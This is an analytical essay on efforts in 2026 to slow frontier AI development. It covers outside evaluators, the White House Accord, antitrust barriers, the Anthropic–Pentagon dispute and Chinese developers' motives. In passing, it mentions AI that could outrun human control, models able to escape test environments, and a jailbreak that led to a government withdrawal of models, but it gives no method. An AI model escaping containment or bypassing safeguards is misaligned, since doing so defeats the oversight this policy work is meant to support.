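Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind the market movements of 14 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not call for a halt to training.

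The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development by itself but would make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

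Amodei preferred "checkpoints" based on what a model can do, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises the essay. For example, a model able to escape common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. He thought companies could more easily get around limits on computing power or on using AI for research. Finke, by contrast, judged a compute cap to be the more promising design.

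Of the possible agreements with China, Amodei considered a ban on AI for biological weapons feasible, a speed limit on self-improving AI barely possible, and a complete pause unlikely any time soon. He also thought democratic countries could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian ones allowed, and he wanted tighter chip controls to preserve that lead. Security competition therefore limits how far his plan can restrain commercial competition.

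None of the laboratory heads who backed Amodei's call could force the others to slow down. According to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), the White House science adviser responded that companies were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly on its pledge, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays for the work itself, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its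 own independent evaluator*. With so much business at stake, Accenture has reasons to avoid offending the company it evaluates.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is in a stronger position to criticise. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

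In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company has reason to judge its own models to be below such a threshold, and METR, an outsider with access to private data, was less sure that they were.

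The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence.

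That explanation is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster research would undermine pacing. But withholding the method also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell the two motives apart. An inspector under an international agreement would face the same conflict, and a foreign government would be less willing than METR's readers to accept conclusions without the evidence.

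METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. This does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. METR based its view on a version it had assessed by 23 September, only eleven days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic had also not promised any particular speed, so METR had no agreed speed against which to check the company.

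### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
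2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how large a model can be or how fast a company can improve it. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

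Much of the voluntary White House AI safety accord described existing practice, and companies could keep those promises without changing what they did. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the signatories had already adopted several of the measures, and that leading laboratories already had controls against cyberattacks, though these did not always work.

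The outside audit, the most demanding layer, is also vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and have it check only a few of them, while another submitted to a thorough review, and both would meet the commitment. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but Accenture's position at Anthropic illustrates the problem.

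An older industry programme gives some reason to doubt that concern for reputation makes companies keep their promises. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, which American chemical companies adopted after the Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that a programme without penalties lets poor performers benefit from the reputation of other members.

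### The November proposals and a lawsuit

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development in general. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

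He described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily, which it hoped to formalise over time. Outsiders can confirm that the evaluators exist, because METR has published its findings. They can't easily confirm his statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, since nobody can observe what the company would have earned otherwise. Anthropic maintains a public, self-reported account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, much as Wang and colleagues recommended for all companies. Critics also suspect that the proposed laws would benefit the companies that propose them.

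Public warnings have also created a legal risk for the companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. If they succeed, the court would impose a limit that the companies would not impose on themselves. If the case only costs the companies money, executives may warn the public less.

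### Whether recruits and customers reward caution

Amodei argues for voluntary restraint on the grounds that it spreads through a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, competition for talent would work against the pressure to cut corners.

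There is suggestive independent evidence that a reputation for safety helps an AI company recruit. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was also growing fast and offering shares that were rising in value. SignalFire's data do not show how many people moved because of safety, or whether OpenAI copied any of Anthropic's practices in response.

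Customers have reacted strongly to at least one controversy. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The next day, 28 February, American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude app rose by about half. OpenAI amended its agreement within days.

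That response was fast, but it concerned surveillance and weapons, which people find easier to picture than the speed of AI research. Users give up little by removing a free app, and one day's figures do not show whether paying customers left. A company that delayed a better model would need more loyalty from its customers, because they would have to accept a worse product.

Staff can press their employer for or against limits on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter supporting limits on military use like Anthropic's. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, a sale the dispute put at risk. The board had not dismissed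 Altman over a specific safety decision, so the episode is limited evidence of how staff would respond to one. It does show that staff can overturn a board's decision within a week when they are nearly unanimous, and that they may have a financial interest in doing so.

Individual departures have had less effect. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team researching how to control superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. The team's leaders resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic to do similar work. His move fits Amodei's account of recruitment, but it did not get OpenAI to keep its promise.

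### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A company can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but it might break the law by agreeing with its competitors to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and a promise among competitors to release fewer or weaker products looks much like a cartel's promise to restrict output. Violations can be crimes, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

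Competitors who agree to limit competition for a good purpose can still break antitrust law. An American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

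Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Parekh, a footnote in the essay suggested an antitrust waiver. Congress could pass one, or it could impose the limit by law, in which case the companies would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and protects the participants from antitrust claims. Sharing safety research carries much less legal risk for companies than agreeing on a common speed of development.

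The companies' intentions may have been better than their record on voluntary promises. Each could lawfully promise only its own conduct, so none could give the others the assurance they needed to slow down without falling behind. This legal limit also gives a company that doesn't want to slow down a respectable excuse.

### Removing a model by government order

The clearest case of a company stopping in 2026 resulted from a government order, not from concern for its reputation. Parekh reports that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for twenty days, and afterwards restricted access to OpenAI's as well. A few days before the order, Amodei had asked the government to block dangerous AI. The order followed a report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Outside experts thought this jailbreak would work on every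 frontier model.

Parekh's newsletter is a secondary account and a critical one, so it is better evidence that the withdrawal happened than of why officials ordered it. Even so, the government removed a leading company's main products within days, whereas the whaling commission took decades to put observers on ships. Anthropic also survived, and it still made an operating profit in the second quarter, when at least part of the withdrawal took place.

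The order was a poor template for limits on AI in other respects. If the flaw affected every frontier model, acting against one company first gave its competitors an advantage. Taking a model off the market also does not stop the company from using it internally or training the next one. The government could stop Anthropic in June but chose in September to let the companies police themselves, so whether a state can restrain a company depends more on its willingness to use its power than on having it.

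## AI companies' national-security arguments and defence contracts

A government has less reason to restrain a company that it regards as a strategic asset. American technology companies have long told the US government that they are strategic assets, and several leading AI developers now also supply the armed forces. If a company broke an international limit to make money, officials who wanted the forbidden model for security reasons could therefore protect it.

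### From Facebook to the AI Action Plan

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared notes for a Senate hearing on how the company handled users' data. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the notes called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument that America is in a technology race with China, which AI companies use today, therefore predates their products. Facebook used it to defend itself against competition law.

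AI companies later applied the argument to their own industry. In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries with different values. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards and called for an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". When his administration invited comments, the companies gave similar warnings but made different requests.

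| Company | Security argument | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state rules |
| Google | Policy will decide a "global AI competition" | A federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is building powerful AI with military uses | Federal testing of powerful models, more energy for data centres and fewer barriers to deployment |
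| Amazon | Security depends on technological progress | Open markets |

OpenAI's and Google's proposals would have saved them money even without close Chinese competitors. OpenAI also argued that America would lose the AI race if American companies could not train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic's request for federal testing is harder to explain by profit alone, since officials would have examined its own models too.

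Trump already saw AI as a race before the companies made their submissions, so the submissions do not show that the companies persuaded the government to adopt that view. Google's submission quoted the phrase about dominance from his order. Companies had an obvious reason to present any request in those terms. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made the same argument in Congress, warning that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law.

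### Anthropic's case for a lead over China

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is the most detailed recent version of the argument. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and China uses their models for repression, cyberattacks and military advantage.

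Anthropic argues that China is now close to the United States in AI partly because Chinese companies use smuggled chips and foreign data centres. American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies can rent them in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also blames "distillation attacks", in which a developer collects another model's answers through fraudulent accounts and trains its own model on them. It wants the government to close the gaps in chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI.

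All three measures would help Anthropic commercially by weakening its Chinese competitors or enlarging its market, but none would loosen a safety rule. Anthropic argues that a close race leads companies to release models too early and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a longer American lead would leave more room for caution. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when America is far ahead.

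The Chinese government could see the same plan as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Anthropic's strategy might give American companies time to slow down, but it might also give China a stronger reason to race. The paper does not explain why China would accept limits while falling further behind.

Security arguments can also support the opposite policy on chips. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the American export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that the world should build its AI on American technology. A week later Nvidia told investors that new restrictions would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Each company's view of national security matches its commercial interests, since Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese models, while Nvidia sells chips and wants Chinese customers.

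That match does not prove that either company is insincere. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders cannot check the figure. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have kept those customers, although cutting them off also kept Claude away from potential competitors.

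### Changes in policy on military use

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google relaxed their rules against military use of their AI. Anthropic allowed many military uses but kept two restrictions.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | In January 2024 it dropped the general ban but still forbade customers to develop weapons |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | In November 2024 it made an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors |
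| Google | A 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons | It dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Broad restrictions on military use | By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign-intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

Google had made its pledge after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it abandoned the pledge, its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in AI. OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, in December 2024 to improve defences against drones. In a television interview with Anduril's chief executive that day, Altman said that America's adversaries were going to use AI and that the United States had to lead.

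These changes made the companies' rules more consistent with their description of AI as a race, since a company that presents its technology as vital to defence would find it hard to refuse to supply the army. They also opened a new market for the companies. Readers cannot tell from the published policies which consideration came first.

### What the Pentagon pays

The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI.

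Even the full amounts would be small compared with the companies' other income. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the Pentagon spends the full amount allowed under each ceiling as fast as possible, over two years for Anthropic and one year for the others.

| Company | Most the Pentagon could pay in a year | Total annual revenue | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 million | $5.7 billion (at the rate of the third quarter of 2025) | 1.8% |
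| OpenAI | $200 million | about $13 billion (2025) | 1.5% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $200 million | $350 billion (2024) | 0.06% |

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown so much that the same $100 million a year would have been about 0.15% of it. Lockheed Martin, a traditional defence contractor, made 73% of its 2024 sales to the US government. Contractors in the nuclear arms race depended similarly on military orders, but the AI companies do not.

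The table leaves out some defence income. Contractors such as Palantir resell access to AI models, and Google shares a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. A company selling at that price is seeking familiarity, influence or later orders.

Google, xAI and OpenAI supplied models for GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened to its staff in December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. By September, officials were describing early deployments of frontier models adapted for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

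### The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon and Anthropic began to disagree in the autumn of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

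On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

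Amodei refused on 26 February. In his statement he argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

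About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from Google, a Pentagon contractor that supplies much of Anthropic's computing power.

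The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. On the morning it arrived, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, had written to him that "we are very close here" on a new agreement.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out. Michael also wrote that an AI model is a "black box" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He reported that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions by telephone, which would have made the armed forces wait for a company's approval. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon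 that the company had no objection to it.

Anthropic replied that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and no longer defended the idea that Anthropic had secret access to its models. As evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, she cited Michael's email and the government's later work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

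The Pentagon won a separate case under a different law. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, partly because it did not want to manage the army's choice of AI supplier "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse certain national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

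Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

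The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Its technology chief confirmed in September that 90% of the work had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October.

In this dispute a company defended a restriction and its government tried to remove it, contrary to the simple view that companies are greedy and governments are responsible. Anthropic also put far more money at risk than its Pentagon agreement was worth. It told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It gained some consumer goodwill, but could not have counted on that.

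Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from buying AI on the terms it wanted, because other developers were willing to sell. A single company can therefore seldom hold its government to a limit. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that a state that decided to break a treaty limit on AI might be able to compel a reluctant company to take part. The breach would then be security-driven, even though a private company trained the model.

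### The argument of "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind race framing that a country should give up safety rules now to win the AI race and deal with the dangers once it is safely ahead. When rival countries all reason this way, they all remove their safeguards and become less safe. The fear of losing the race also weakens international agreements, because each government expects a binding rule to restrain it more than its rival. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, but their only binding commitment was to meet again.

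Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

1. A short burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first brings more security than rapid, lightly regulated development takes away.

Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index against the first. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and almost twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024. Published research, open models, cheaper computing and researchers who change jobs all help a follower catch up.

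The gap closed less than these figures suggest. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but two models that answer most questions correctly will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. Finke's more recent estimate of a seven-month lead suggests that American developers are still ahead, but not securely.

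Leads could also last longer in future. Anthropic expects AI to do more of the research that produces the next models, which would let a developer with better models and more computers improve faster than its followers. If that is right, evidence from 2024 is a poor guide to how long a lead would last in 2028. This disagreement matters for treaties as well as domestic rules, because in the repeated game described earlier, restraint became impossible once the chance of a permanent lead was high enough. An agreement would be easier to sustain if Abiri's figures still hold than if Anthropic's forecast is right.

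Even a short lead in AI can be useful to an army. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have found such flaws first, and a lead of a few months might be enough to break into important systems. Abiri accepts that a temporary lead would justify some sacrifice if it brought a decisive benefit, but doubts that it would bring one.

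Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, which has usually had small effects on companies' competitiveness and has sometimes led to better technology. A requirement to test or document AI models might have similar effects. But training caps and speed limits are meant to slow development, so this evidence does not apply to them.

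The third assumption is the hardest to test. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, to spread the knowledge needed to make biological weapons later, and eventually to encourage countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Katzke and Futerman made a similar case about superintelligence. Both arguments depend on forecasts, and a government that thinks the dangers are manageable will still want to be ahead of its rivals.

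If Abiri is right on all three points, countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that dropped its safety rules while its rival kept them would gain nothing, so each should keep them whatever the other does. Abiri attributes continued deregulation to domestic interests, because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Deregulation would then be partly profit-driven, even when officials defend it on security grounds. It is also possible that officials understand the evidence but weigh the risk of falling behind more heavily than Abiri does.

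The warning that China would overtake a restricted America is also weaker against a treaty than against a domestic law, because it assumes that China faces no restriction. Opponents of a mutual limit would have to argue that China would cheat or that the terms favoured it, and verification could address at least the first objection. Several of the companies that warned about China in 2025 called for pacing in 2026.

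### When officials want the model too

A regulator can deter a profitable breach only if the company expects to pay the fine. In the earlier example of an oversized training run, a fine above $10 billion was enough. If the army uses the company's models and officials would quietly waive half of all such fines, the fine must exceed $20 billion, and if they would always waive it, no fine is large enough.

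A foreign government that discovered a company's breach would see only that the other side had cheated and gained a stronger model, so it would have reason to respond as though the state had planned the breach. Race framing can therefore turn a commercial violation into an international one even if the company's motive hasn't changed.

There is little direct evidence that officials would act this way, because no limit exists for them to waive. The closest parallel is the government's treatment of Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Officials called Anthropic an unacceptable security risk in March, but by April they were discussing how to use Mythos. This suggests that officials can set aside a declared policy within weeks if a model is useful enough.

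Defence ties can also strengthen a government's control. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude that it planned to use before deploying it, and such work gives officials knowledge that an ordinary regulator may lack. A company that depends on security clearances has reason to stay on good terms with the government that grants them. But AI companies earn so little from defence that losing a contract would barely affect them. The government's leverage over Anthropic came instead from threats to its other business, which Hegseth used to demand fewer restrictions.

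Some laws already exempt military AI, including the EU's AI Act, which Constantin notes excludes defence entirely. A similar exemption in a treaty would especially damage a cap on training, because a general-purpose model trained for an army can also write software for a bank. A company could train a model above the cap under a defence contract and then ask to sell it to everyone else.

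## Commercial and state motives in Chinese AI companies

Americans who argue against slowing AI development often treat Chinese AI developers as instruments of their government. If they are right, Beijing could stop the developers whenever it chose, and the main danger to an international limit would be that the state itself defects for security reasons. If the developers mostly want revenue, Beijing would have to police them, as Washington would have to police American companies.

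### Who owns four Chinese developers

| Company | Main owners | State investors | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | About 19% of the money it raised in 2026 | Not published |
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | 1% of a media subsidiary | 996 billion yuan (year to March 2025) |
| Moonshot | Its founders, technology companies and venture funds | China Mobile, among others | $300 million a year (at the June 2026 rate) |
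| Z.ai | Its founders and public shareholders | State funds, before it listed | 724 million yuan (2025) |

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang, had paid for everything, as Dina reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion of Liang's own money. Many had expected a state chip fund to lead the investment. Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) that Liang told investors the company cared only about making its models more intelligent. That ambition is neither a profit motive nor a security motive, and a fine might do little to deter a founder who has it.

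The state's role in funding DeepSeek then grew quickly. State investors supplied 2% of the first round and 27% of a second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If state investors own 27% of that stake, their second-round holding is less than 5% of DeepSeek.

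State investors may have more influence over DeepSeek than their stake suggests. In the first funding round, outside investors had to give up their votes and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Only the national AI fund was exempt, although it invested just 1 billion yuan. An investor interested only in a return would have had little use for that exemption.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, looks more like an American start-up. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It still needs cash, which is one reason it has considered listing in both Hong Kong and Shanghai (Ruberry, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026). It has negotiated with Microsoft, Amazon and Google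 about hosting Kimi in return for a share of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

Alibaba is a shopping and cloud-computing group that develops the Qwen models and has invested in Moonshot. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. A state entity owns a "golden share", a stake of about 1% that usually comes with a board seat, in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries.

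### Z.ai's $5 billion

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University in 2019 (Caixin Global, 2025) and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025, but its adjusted net loss was 3.18 billion yuan, over four times its revenue (Caixin Global, 2026).

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower AI development, Z.ai announced that it had raised $5 billion, about $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from bonds that investors can convert into shares. According to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026), about 60% of the money will pay for next-generation models and a "fully self-training system". Amodei had cited AI that speeds up the development of its successors as a main reason for slowing down.

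Z.ai's $3bn of zero-interest bonds give it a strong reason to resist a limit in the coming year. The bonds fall due in September 2027. Investors will want to convert them into shares if the share price rises above HK$892.50, which is 25% more than buyers of the new shares paid. If it doesn't, Z.ai must repay about 20 billion yuan in cash, nearly 28 times its 2025 revenue. Analysts had already expected the company to keep raising money for about three years (Dina, 2026, *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*). A company in this position may give little weight to the later benefits of restraint.

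Z.ai's shares fell by as much as 10.5% on 14 September, the first trading day after both announcements (Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion*). They dropped from HK$793 to about HK$710, close to the HK$714 price of the new shares, so the share sale could explain the whole fall. Three days later they closed at HK$740. Z.ai had raised its target for year-end recurring revenue from $2.4 billion to $3 billion (Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*).

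### Open models and military customers

All four companies have released models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. This can be good business because free models attract developers, some of whom later pay for a hosted version or for computing. Alibaba sells that computing itself and has kept some of its strongest models closed. Yicai Global reported that Z.ai nearly ran out of computing power after releasing a model in February 2026 and suspended sales of its main product. Z.ai's managers said in September that computing was no longer a major constraint on short-term growth. The company has also signed agreements under which cloud providers run its models and share the income, so it depends less on its own computers. Moonshot, whose computers have struggled to meet demand for Kimi K3, would benefit from similar deals.

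Open release could also serve the state by weakening American competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China trains open models on the outputs of American ones and releases them in a way that damages the leading American companies. These releases do cause damage, but a company trying to win customers from a stronger competitor might do the same without instructions from the state.

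Open weights also make military links harder to interpret, because an army can install an open model without the developer's help or knowledge. An American official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers. The official also accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting military and intelligence work. That would be much stronger evidence of a state motive, but the official did not publish proof.

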